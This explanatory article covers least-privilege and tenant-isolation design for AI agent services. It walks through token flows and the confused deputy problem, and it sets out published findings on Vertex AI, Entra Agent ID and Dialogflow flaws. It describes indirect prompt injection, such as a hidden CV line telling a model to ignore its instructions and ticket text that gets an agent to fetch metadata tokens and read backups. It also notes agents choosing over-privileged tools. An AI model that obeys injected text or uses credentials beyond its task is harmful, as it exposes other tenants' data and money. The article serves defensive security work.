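# Least-privilege design for AI services: limiting excessive permissions and keeping customers' data apart

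## What least privilege and tenant isolation mean for an AI service

An AI service is software that people or other programs use over a network and that relies on a machine-learning model, now usually a large language model, for part of its work. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a coding assistant. Most companies that offer AI services rent the machines from a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Many serve all their customers from one installation, because a separate copy for each would cost more.

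In such an installation, each customer is a tenant, meaning one of several customers whose data or workloads share the same infrastructure. Tenant isolation means the barriers that stop one tenant from reading or affecting another's data and workloads. Least privilege is the older and more general principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It applies even when there is a single customer.

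### The parts of the service

A hypothetical software company sells a support assistant to 200 customer companies. Each customer company is a tenant with 5,000 support tickets, so the ticket store holds a million. Members of the public write the tickets and can put any text in them. Support workers at the tenant companies give the assistant requests in ordinary English. The assistant has three tools: a ticket search, a tool that refunds shoppers, and a code runner that executes short programs written by the model, for instance to add up a column of figures.

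The model server holds the language model and only takes in text and returns text. The agent loop is ordinary program code that sends text to the model, reads the reply, makes any tool call the reply contains, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. An agent is a language model in such a loop, choosing and making tool calls to finish a task. A tool is any function the agent can call. The data stores sit behind the tools and hold the tickets, the assistant's reference documents, its memory of earlier conversations and its logs. The cloud platform supplies the machines, the network and the system of identities and permissions that all these parts run on.

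Tenants can share almost any of these parts. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* lists memory, knowledge, tools and guardrails as the parts of an agent that a provider may have to make specific to each tenant, but notes that not every agent needs separate copies of everything.

### The path of one request

Programs on a cloud platform have their own identities, called service accounts. When a program calls another, it usually proves its identity with an access token, a temporary credential that lets whoever holds it act as that identity. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard that many services follow when they issue these tokens. In its example, a printing service needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token with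 a limited lifetime and scope, so she doesn't have to share her password. The scope, which is written into the token, limits the interfaces the token works with. Scopes tend to be coarse. For example, a scope for reading files doesn't specify which files the task requires, or why.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mechanisms to agents. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One of the task force's working groups adopted the draft, and a successor document had replaced it by September 2026. The draft traces a request in six steps. Here is that path for the support assistant, with the tool's own query to the ticket store spelled out.

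| Step | What happens | Identity that acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A support worker asks whether a shopper's ticket justifies a refund | The worker, whose login token can also carry the name of the tenant |
| 2 | The agent loop sends the request, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions to the model server | The agent's service account |
| 3 | The model returns text that contains a proposed ticket search | None |
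| 4 | The agent loop calls the search tool | The agent, on behalf of the worker |
| 5 | The search tool queries the ticket store and returns the ticket to the agent loop | The tool's service account, or a new token issued for this worker or tenant |
| 6 | The agent loop goes back to step 2 with the ticket added, or sends the worker an answer | The agent's service account |

No identity acts at step 3 because the model should have no credentials. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement because a model that could read a password or token might misuse it, or hostile text might get the model to print it. At step 4, the token should carry the agent's name in the "client_id" field and the worker's name in the "sub" field, and the tool must consider both when deciding whether to allow the call.

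The worker's name is most easily lost at step 5. The simplest search tool to build logs in to the ticket store under its own service account, but then the store cannot identify the worker or tenant requesting the ticket. Passing the agent's token on to the store would keep the name, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against it because every extra program that handles a token is another place it could be stolen. They recommend that the tool exchange the token for a new one. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a variant in which the agent passes the tenant's name to the tool server, which uses it to obtain credentials that work only for that tenant's resources.

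The table leaves out one identity. The machines that run the agent loop and the tools usually have their own service accounts from the cloud platform, sometimes with broad permissions by default.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual source for the principle of least privilege is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program cannot accidentally destroy what it has no permission to touch. Another was that when someone misuses a permission, the investigator has to examine every program that holds it, and a short list makes that feasible. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority on every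 access to every object.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but it does not settle on whose behalf the program uses that authority. Hardy named this second problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer entered the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and debugging output overwrote the billing records.

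The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler got its licence. According to Hardy, the compiler then had authority from two sources, the licence and the customer who had started it, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. This made it a confused deputy, a program with broad authority that someone without that authority can induce to use it for them.

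Least privilege would have prevented only part of the problem. The compiler needed to write one file and had permission to write to a whole directory, so a narrower permission would have saved the billing records. But as Hardy points out, the customer could still have entered the name of the statistics file and ruined that. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no rights to the billing records has no reference to them to give.

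The search tool at step 5 is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has its own service account and works for a support worker with fewer rights than that account.

### Two separate failures

A service can have excess privileges even with a single customer. If the support assistant had only one tenant but the search tool's account could delete tickets as well as read them, the design would still violate least privilege.

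An isolation failure occurs when one tenant's data or influence reaches another tenant. This can happen even when no program has more permissions than it needs. For example, a shared model server must process every tenant's text, and one tenant may still learn something about another's prompts from the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for reuse.

Ordinary access checks do not close this gap. AWS's *Tenant isolation*, part of a white paper that AWS now keeps for historical reference, makes a point that still holds. A user can be authenticated (the system knows who they are) and authorised (their role permits the function they are using) and still reach another tenant's resources. A worker who has logged in properly, and whose job includes searching tickets, passes both checks even if the search returns another company's ticket. Isolation requires a further check that the ticket and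 the request belong to the same tenant. Even with that check, tenants who share a processor, a model and a network do not have what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as "complete isolation", in which no information or control can flow between compartments.

How much isolation least privilege requires depends on how "the job" is defined. Over a working day, the search tool has to read tickets from all 200 tenants, so an account that can read all one million tickets is not excessive for that job. But the single request in the table concerns one ticket, and for that request the same account can read 999,999 tickets too many. A team can therefore review its service accounts, find each one justified by what the service does in general, and still have only the search tool's own code keeping tenants' data apart.

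The two failures compound if an attacker gets control of a shared component. Suppose a bug lets someone run commands as the search tool. The attacker could read 5,000 tickets if the tool's account served one tenant, but a million if it served 200, and 199 of those companies may have had nothing to do with how the attacker got in. If the account can also write to the store, the attacker can alter or delete those tickets, and if it also works with the refund tool's interface, the attacker could cause financial losses too. Any component may have a bug, and the damage depends largely on the permissions that component has.

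### Why an agent makes both harder

A conventional program does the same few things each time, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone runs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An Android app has a fixed purpose, its developer chooses permissions to match, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no such code to read because it works out its actions after the user makes a request.

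Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to report that the work is finished. Least privilege for that task means permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request came in. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. It could start over with a new policy, which is safe but discards the context it has built up. If it keeps the context, text that a stranger wrote on the issue page may influence the new policy.

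That influence is the second difficulty. Prompt injection is text that makes a model reading it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application for interview. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. A shopper who writes a support ticket is in the same position.

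Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form and the database executed them. The attack became rare after programmers learned to send commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could rewrite Hardy's compiler to declare which authority it was using for each write, but a model's statement of whose instructions it is following is generated from the text it has read, including the attacker's.

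Blocking every instruction from outside would not work, since agents depend on some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and that an agent summarising one issue may properly follow its reference to a second. Training a model to refuse bad instructions helps, but they argue that if it refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%, using automated search to find the inputs that get through.

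Hostile text in one tenant's ticket can open another tenant's records only by making the agent request them, and the request succeeds only if the identity behind the call has permission. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way around access control, a form of the confused deputy problem. They argue that the model's output should be one input to the decision on whether to allow a call, never the decision itself. Code that the model cannot rewrite should make that decision at the moment of the tool call, between steps 3 and 4 in the table. They also note that a system behind a tool, such as an email inbox, both needs protection and can supply text that attacks the agent. The same is true of a ticket store.

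David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple, but following it would make many products less useful. If applied strictly, it would leave the support assistant with no more power than an anonymous shopper as soon as it opened its first ticket, even though customers pay for it to read tickets.

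## Listing everything an AI service can already reach

An identity's reach is everything it could read, change or delete with its permissions, whether or not it uses them. The developer's design documents are a poor guide to that reach, because cloud platforms create identities and grant permissions that no developer asked for. Reviewers therefore start an inventory from the platform's records. They list every identity the service runs under, work out what each can do, compare that with what each has done, and then look at what several agents could do together.

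### Identities the provider creates

The software company behind the support assistant knows about the service accounts it made itself, one for the agent loop and one for each tool. On Google Cloud, a full list would also include service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can use a customer's resources. They are unrelated to AI agents. Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists nine for the AI platform's main programming interface alone. Google automatically gives six of them a role on the customer's whole project, the container that holds a customer's resources and permissions. Google creates service agents some time after the customer starts using an interface and can introduce new ones at any time, so a list made at launch can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing.

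Three of the six hold the same role, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* gives a very long list of its permissions. An identity with that role can read and update tables in BigQuery (Google's data warehouse), create and delete virtual machines, and obtain access tokens for other service accounts. The token permission deserves a separate line in the inventory because an identity that can get another account's token can act as that account and reach everything it can reach.

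The documentation is incomplete, so administrators also need to check the live project. The table of service agents on that same page has only five rows. Three of them are not among the nine, and the table omits the identity that deployed agents run under by default. In the Google Cloud console, the permissions page shows service agents only if an administrator ticks a box labelled "Include Google-provided role grants". Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a field, "effectiveIdentity", that shows which account each agent uses.

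The inventory should also record which programs share an identity. The address of Google's default account for agents contains the project's number but nothing about the agent, so all agents in a project that use the default share one account. If someone adds a role to that account to get one agent working, the others get that role too.

### Working out effective permissions

Effective permissions are what an identity can do once all grants, scopes and blocking rules are combined. On Google Cloud the calculation is roughly:

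E = (G ∩ S ∩ B) − D

G is everything the identity's roles grant. A role on a project applies to every resource in it, while a role on a single resource applies only to that resource. S is everything the token's scopes allow. B is the set of resources inside any access boundary. An access boundary is a rule that confines an identity to certain resources, such as one folder, regardless of its other permissions. D is everything a deny policy forbids. If E includes permission to get another account's token, that account needs the same calculation.

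An agent may be able to reach more than the platform's permission records show. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can cause the deployment to perform, including through credentials held by a tool server. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. If the user supplies an older type of token with a broad scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them on every repository open to that user. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. The other tools and repositories still belong in the inventory, even though they don't appear in any cloud role.

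### The Vertex AI findings

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems, and its Agent Engine runs agents that customers write. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, which showed how much one such agent could reach by default. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and gave it a tool that sent a request to the metadata service, the internal address from which a running workload can fetch its own credentials. Without having to break into anything, they got back the name of the project hosting the agent, the identity it ran under, the machine's scopes and a working access token. The identity was the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which Google attached by default.

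The researchers could use that token to list and read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. The default account came with these permissions, whether or not an agent needed stored files.

The token also gave access to some of Google's own resources. Logs from the deployment contained the names of private repositories of container images, the packaged software that Google uses to run the service. An ordinary customer account could not open these repositories, but the service agent's token could, and it also let the researchers list other restricted images they had not known about. The token could also read storage buckets in the "tenant project", which Google manages and dedicates to a single agent deployment. These buckets held files from the deployment, including a build file with the names of internal Google projects and buckets. The researchers tried to access one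 of those internal buckets but lacked permission and got no data.

One of the files held the agent's code in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. Unit 42 warned that an attacker who altered the file might gain a lasting backdoor, but did not test this.

The researchers reached a customer project they controlled, the tenant project for their own agent, and Google's software. They reported no access to another customer's data. They showed serious excess privilege that crossed the boundary between customer and provider, but they did not show a failure of isolation between tenants. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI, which is more than Unit 42's evidence supports.

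The token's scopes were broader still, covering the Google Workspace apps Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. But a scope alone gives no access, and Google did not grant the matching Workspace permissions by default, so the agent could not read anyone's email. Unit 42 still considers the scopes a weakness because they would not limit the agent's access if an administrator later granted those permissions.

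Unit 42 deployed its malicious agent itself, so it did not show how an outsider would get one running. Its researchers suggest that an attacker could publish a ready-made agent and wait for a company to deploy it. Two months earlier, *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber, had described routes for someone already inside the project with few permissions.

Their first route needed only permission to update an existing agent. They hid code in a currency-conversion tool, and the next time someone used the tool, the code gave them remote control of the agent's machine. They did not need permission to write to the project's storage, because the update process accepted files from a public bucket in any account. From there they could fetch the same service agent's token that Unit 42 later obtained. The token gave access to the storage buckets and to the chat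 sessions and stored memories of agents in the project. If the support assistant ran this way, one employee with update rights could read conversations from all 200 tenants.

The other route used Ray on Vertex AI, a feature for spreading large computing jobs over a cluster of machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could use Google's console to open a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. The user could then fetch another service agent's token and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data.

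That second service agent's role also included permission to get other accounts' tokens, but the Ray token's scope was too narrow to allow it. In Unit 42's case, the token's scope was broad but harmless without the matching grant. A reviewer who checked only roles or only scopes would have overestimated what one of these tokens could reach.

Shparaga and Hasson call both routes confused deputy attacks. Here the attacker takes the deputy's token and can use it directly, which gives them more power than the customer in Hardy's story, who could only get the compiler to misuse its authority.

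### Google's response and the current defaults

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", although it passed the report to its product team to decide whether they needed a fix. After Unit 42's later report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. It also advised customers to bring their own service account, replacing the default identity with one they control. Unit 42 adds that Google has changed the development kit's deployment process, so the original test code may no longer work.

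Unit 42 also asked whether an attacker could alter the images that Google uses in production, which might have let an attack on one customer spread to many others. According to Unit 42, Google confirmed that it has controls, which nobody can override, to stop the service agent from altering those images. Unit 42 does not describe testing the controls itself.

Google in effect treats the default permissions as a starting point and leaves customers to narrow them. A managed service needs some permissions to run, but the same platform has a much narrower default for the containers that serve a model's predictions. Google Cloud documents that their default account can read the model's files, and warns developers not to rely on it for anything more.

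By July 2026 Google's documentation called the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and its agent service Agent Runtime, but the old default account, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, still existed. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, an agent that uses a service account runs as either that account or a custom one. Google has also added a separate identity for each agent, and Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists it as generally available for Agent Runtime. This identity starts with access to the agent's own sessions and memories, but the developer has to select it when creating the agent. An inventory therefore has to check which identity each agent uses. It should also include a dated copy of the default role's permission list, which Google publishes separately.

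### The support assistant's inventory

Suppose the software company runs the agent loop and the code runner under a default account that can read every storage bucket in its project. The company also backs up the ticket store to one of those buckets every night. Its inventory might begin like this.

| Part | What its job needs | What its identity can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Read the tickets of the tenant making the request | Read and delete all 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 tickets |
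| Refund tool | Refund shoppers of the tenant making the request | Issue refunds for all 200 tenants |
| Agent loop | Call the model and the tools | Read every bucket, including the backup of 1,000,000 tickets |
| Code runner | Run short calculations | Read every bucket, including the backup of 1,000,000 tickets |

The ticket search is the obvious problem, and its one shared credential gives access to more data as the company adds customers, even if its permissions never change. When the company signs its 201st customer, the credential gives access to another 5,000 tickets.

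The code runner is easier to miss because it has no permission on the ticket store and so would not appear in a review of who can open that store. But a hidden instruction in one ticket could lead the model to write a program that gets a token from the metadata service and then reads the backup, and the code runner would run it. The inventory therefore has to cover copies of the data as well as the main store.

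### Permissions granted and permissions used

The next step is to compare the permissions each identity holds with the ones it has used, according to access logs. If the search tool's account can delete tickets but several months of logs show only reads, the delete permission is a candidate for removal.

Two measurements suggest that the gap between the permissions granted and those needed is usually large. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues, in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test software automatically, had more privileges than they needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite both figures in proposing a method for letting an agent's permissions expand and contract, and cite the Microsoft report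 through a post by Joy Chik on the Microsoft Security Blog of 30 March 2023.

Neither figure is about AI agents, and both predate most of them. Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions, measured how many of the permissions granted to identities were used. The GitHub figure counts workflows with any excess permissions, so a workflow with one needless permission counts the same as one with dozens. Only about 900 of the 447,000 workflows had no excess. Together, the figures make it likely that a service nobody has reviewed has excess permissions, but they don't show how many permissions a particular agent could lose.

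A permission that looks unused may still be needed. An account that restores backups may use its main permission once a year, so a three-month log could make that permission look safe to remove. An agent's log can also include permissions the agent didn't need, because it chose a more powerful tool than the task required. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. The logs therefore provide a first draft of the list of permissions an agent needs, which someone who knows the task has to correct.

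### What several agents can do together

An inventory that reviews each identity separately can miss what several can do together, even if each list of permissions looks sensible. Suppose the company splits the support assistant into two agents. A reading agent opens tickets and writes summaries but cannot pay anyone. A refund agent issues refunds based on those summaries and never opens a ticket. An instruction that a shopper hides in a ticket could pass through the reading agent's summary and cause the refund agent to make a payment.

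Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such combinations before the agents run. The method first places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments, teams and single resources below. If the smallest unit containing two resources is at depth D, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1). This gives 1/2 for resources with only the whole company in common, 1/8 for the same division, 1/32 for the same department and 1/128 for the same team. Parisel multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2 and calls the result the blast radius of a pair of actions. In his example, a sensitive Finance resource and a sensitive Engineering resource in the same division have a blast radius of 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

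The next step is to work out which agents can influence which others. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as influence in both directions, since even a reply to a delegated task can carry a prompt injection back. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the largest blast radius between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct communication, it is the largest blast radius between any of their permitted actions. The company picks a threshold, and only influence at or above it becomes a link in a graph of agents. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through the links.

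A design passes if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set budget, if the company has explicitly allowed every link, and if no group of agents meets the test for what Parisel calls collusion. The word doesn't imply that the agents intend anything. The test is met in any of these cases:

- An agent that approves access can influence the agent whose access it approves.
- An agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it.
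- A chain of influence connects permissions in two areas that company policy keeps apart.

In the worked example, one agent puts evidence in a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release a file to the first. Both stay well within the budget, with an effective span of about 0.22 against a limit of 0.5. Both would also pass a review of their separate permissions, even though the first agent supplies evidence for a decision about its own access. In the support case, the third test would flag the reading agent and the refund agent if the company had declared tickets and payments to be separate areas and the influence between them met the threshold.

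The quality of the analysis depends on how well the company builds the tree, labels what is sensitive, and records which approvals unlock which resources. The company also has to rerun the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. The model doesn't account for time or the order in which agents act, and it treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart because they involve the same resource. A flagged combination warrants a closer look but doesn't prove that an attack would work. Parisel's example is invented, and he leaves the accuracy of the method to future work.

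The collusion test checks only links that meet the threshold, so it can miss a requester that influences its approver. If both agents worked only with one team's resources, the largest possible influence between them would be 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. That is far below the example's threshold of about 0.22, so the pair would pass the test even if the requester could write the approver's evidence. A low enough threshold would flag the pair, but it would also add links between other agents for someone to review.

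## Giving the service a narrow identity, short-lived credentials and a closed network

The inventory of the support assistant showed that a default account let both the agent loop and the code runner read a backup of all one million tickets. To remove that access, the software company can give each part its own identity, a role with only the permissions it needs, credentials that expire quickly, and a short list of addresses it may contact.

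| Part | Permissions | Metadata service | Outbound connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Read tickets | Open | Ticket store |
| Refund tool | Issue refunds | Open | Payment company |
| Agent loop | Call the model and the tools | Open | Model server and the three tools |
| Code runner | None | Blocked | None |

A hidden instruction in a ticket could still lead the model to write a program that looks for the backup. But the code runner could no longer get a token from the metadata service, its identity would have no permission to read the backup anyway, and the program could send data only to the agent loop. The ticket search would still have access to every tenant's tickets. Narrowing that access requires tokens that carry the requesting user's authority.

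### One identity and one role for each part

Choosing an identity's permissions takes longer than creating the identity. A custom role is a list of permissions that the team writes itself instead of using the cloud provider's ready-made role. The team can start with the list it drafted from the access logs, run the service in a test environment, and add any missing permissions. Each new feature may need more testing, and if testing misses a permission the service needs, the service will fail while customers are using it. Broad defaults spare teams this work, which helps explain why the default account in Unit 42's Vertex AI research could read every storage bucket in a project.

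Test systems need narrow roles too. In November 2026 an attacker broke into Defang, which deploys customers' software to the cloud, through an app its developers used for testing. Defang (2026) told its customers that it had installed the app on only two of its code repositories but had given the app more permissions than it needed. The attacker, acting as the app, added code to one repository and tagged it as a release. Defang's production environment trusted release tags, so the code ran with access to the production credentials. The attacker copied the credentials and used them to download the main database. Defang confirmed the theft 11 days later.

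### Credentials for a verified workload

In the older approach, a program proves its identity with a stored key, a secret that sits in a file or a setting and usually works from anywhere until someone revokes it. With workload identity, the platform issues credentials to a running program after checking where it runs. TrueFoundry's *Agent Governance with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes one common arrangement, based on an open standard (SPIFFE) and the software that implements it (SPIRE). SPIRE verifies the running workload, then gives it a short-lived identity document and keeps replacing that document automatically, so the agent never holds a long-lived secret. The receiving service validates the document much as it would a user's login token.

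The first check needs evidence from the platform. According to Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, SPIRE on a Google virtual machine fetches a Google-signed token from the metadata service and presents it to a central server, which can be set to accept only machines from listed projects. The same idea works between companies, since Google Cloud lets an outside program exchange a suitable certificate for a short-lived Google token. The customer can restrict the exchange to one named workload, and can therefore give a supplier access without handing over a key.

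Workload identity requires someone to run the issuing server, and every receiving service has to accept the credentials it issues. Many outside services accept only an API key, so most companies will still have some stored secrets to protect. Verifying a workload also doesn't reveal whether an attacker has taken it over, and an attacker who can run code inside it can usually get its tokens.

The lifetime of a credential determines how long a stolen copy stays useful. If the software company replaces a stored key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for another 45 days on average. With a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes, but the token has to be renewed 2,160 times in 90 days instead of once. Software handles the renewals, but a fault in the issuing server can stop the whole service within an hour, and a task that runs for more than an hour has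 to fetch a new token partway through. Short lifetimes help most once the attacker has lost access, because an attacker who is still inside can take the next token.

### Agent identities from Google, AWS and Microsoft

All three companies now offer identities made for agents. On Google Cloud, an agent with its own identity also gets a certificate valid for 24 hours. By default, the agent's access tokens work only with that certificate, so a thief can't copy a token and use it on another machine. Malicious code inside the agent could still use the token there. Administrators can also set an access boundary for the agent, and Google's network perimeter rules support these identities in preview.

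The identity belongs to one deployment of an agent. If a team deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new identity with no roles, and someone has to grant the roles again. This prevents a replacement from silently inheriting access. But Google Cloud leaves the old grants in place, inactive, until someone removes them by hand. A team that replaced ten agents every week would leave at least 520 inactive grants in a year.

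AWS takes a different approach in its AgentCore Identity product. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes an identity that stays the same across deployment environments and types of credential. Much of the protection comes from a vault that stores tokens and API keys for other services. AWS releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it, and administrators can set policies on which identities can fetch which credentials. This suits an agent that calls many outside services. However, administrators have another set of policies to maintain, and the vault may still contain API keys that would work from anywhere if they leaked.

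Microsoft's Entra Agent ID was still in preview when the security company Silverfort examined it in early 2026. Entra ID is the directory where an organisation manages its users and programs. A program signs in as a "service principal", its identity within that organisation. Microsoft built agent identities as a special kind of service principal, which administrators create from templates called blueprints. It also added a role called Agent ID Administrator for managing these identities. According to Microsoft's documentation, the role applied only to objects related to agents.

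Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that, despite this limit, someone with the role could become the owner of any application's service principal in the organisation, including those with no connection to agents. An owner can add a secret and use it to sign in as the application, with all its permissions. In a demonstration, a test user with only the agent role took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole directory. Silverfort thinks the check on ownership changes did not distinguish agents' service principals from other ones.

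An attacker first needed to hold the role, which few organisations had assigned. But about 99% of the organisations in Silverfort's customer data had at least one privileged service principal to take over, and just over half already used agent identities. Entra's administration screens also didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so administrators might have assigned it without much thought. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, finished rolling out a fix by 9 April and paid Silverfort a bounty. Holders of the role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

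Separate agent identities thus create a new kind of administrator, who belongs in the inventory alongside the accounts that can get other accounts' tokens.

### Blocking the metadata service and outbound traffic

A company can't block the metadata service everywhere. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, agents fetch their access tokens from it when they run on Cloud Run, which runs customers' software without requiring them to manage machines. The support assistant's agent loop therefore needs access to the metadata service, but the code runner doesn't. The company can run model-written programs in a separate environment that can't reach the metadata service, but it must then maintain that environment and pass data in and out.

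Outbound limits allow a workload to connect only to listed addresses. Someone has to update the list whenever the company adds a tool or a supplier moves to a new address. The code runner can no longer download software libraries while it works, so developers have to package them in advance. An agent whose job is to browse the web can't have a short list.

A flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots, involved both the metadata service and outbound traffic. Developers could add their own Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot. A project's chatbots all ran their Code Blocks in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect. *Rogue Agent* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes how someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take over the others in the project that used Code Blocks. The attacker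 would add a Code Block that replaced the file the environment used to run everyone's Code Blocks. The attacker's version would then run whenever a user wrote to any of those chatbots. It could read the conversation, send it to an outside server, and make the chatbot ask the user to log in again. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, and the customer's logs would not record the altered file.

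Administrators could restrict the edit permission to a single agent, but anyone with that permission could also run any code in the shared environment. If the software company had built a chatbot with Code Blocks for each of its 200 tenants in one project, someone with edit rights on one chatbot could have read the conversations of the other 199.

The environment could also connect to any address on the internet. This was true even for customers who used VPC Service Controls, Google's feature for keeping data inside a defined perimeter, because Google ran the Code Blocks outside that perimeter. Blocking outbound connections would not have stopped an attacker from changing the chatbots' replies, but would have made the conversations much harder to collect. The list of allowed addresses would have had to be precise, because in the attack that Varonis describes, the altered file came from a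 public bucket on Google's own storage service. A rule that allowed the whole service would have let the file through.

Varonis also got access tokens from the metadata service. The tokens belonged to a Google account with few permissions, which limited the harm. But Varonis argues that an environment for running code should never have access to the metadata service. If Google had later given that account more permissions, anyone who could run a Code Block would have gained them too.

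Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and both companies advised customers to review past changes to their agents. Customers were no longer exposed when Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) appeared in July. Varonis had tested the attack only in its own project and knew of no real-world use of it. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needed the edit permission beforehand, so in practice the attacker would have been a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

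### The October 2026 platform breaches

Many companies run their AI software on developer platforms and store the keys it needs there too, often as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. One break-in at a platform can then expose the keys of thousands of customers. In May 2026, SecurityWeek reported that hackers had reached customers' AI keys through an AWS account at Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI systems. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the security company Wiz counted at least nine platforms that had disclosed incidents in October, and they added three more by 3 November. They found no single flaw behind the attacks, but the attackers consistently looked for stored variables that gave access to AI models.

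Thieves can easily profit from such keys by reselling the access while the owner pays for it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

The companies have disclosed very different amounts about how the attackers got in.

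| Platform | Cause the company has given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | A flaw in its build system, then a credential that another internal system wrongly accepted | Confirmed, with a detailed timeline |
| Fireworks AI, 6 October | Stolen internal credentials | Confirmed, but not how the attackers got them |
| Fireworks AI, 23–24 October | A break-in at an outside cloud provider | Confirmed in outline |
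| Zeabur and Lightning AI | Access to credentials | Attributed by the companies |
| OpenCode | A "legacy system" | Attributed by the company, with little detail |
| Warp | An outside supplier | Suggested |
| Northflank | None | Undisclosed as of 31 October |

Northflank could not tell customers which keys were safe, and told them to assume that the attackers had decrypted every variable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Zeabur had already had a breach in August. It admitted afterwards that it had fallen short in managing internal credentials, dividing permissions and isolating customers on shared machines, as *Zeabur宣布將停止營運* (孫, 2026) reports. Less than seven weeks later, attackers got into its database. This October breach exposed 321,810 accounts, according to Lojo's *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (2026). Zeabur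 has since decided to close at the end of December.

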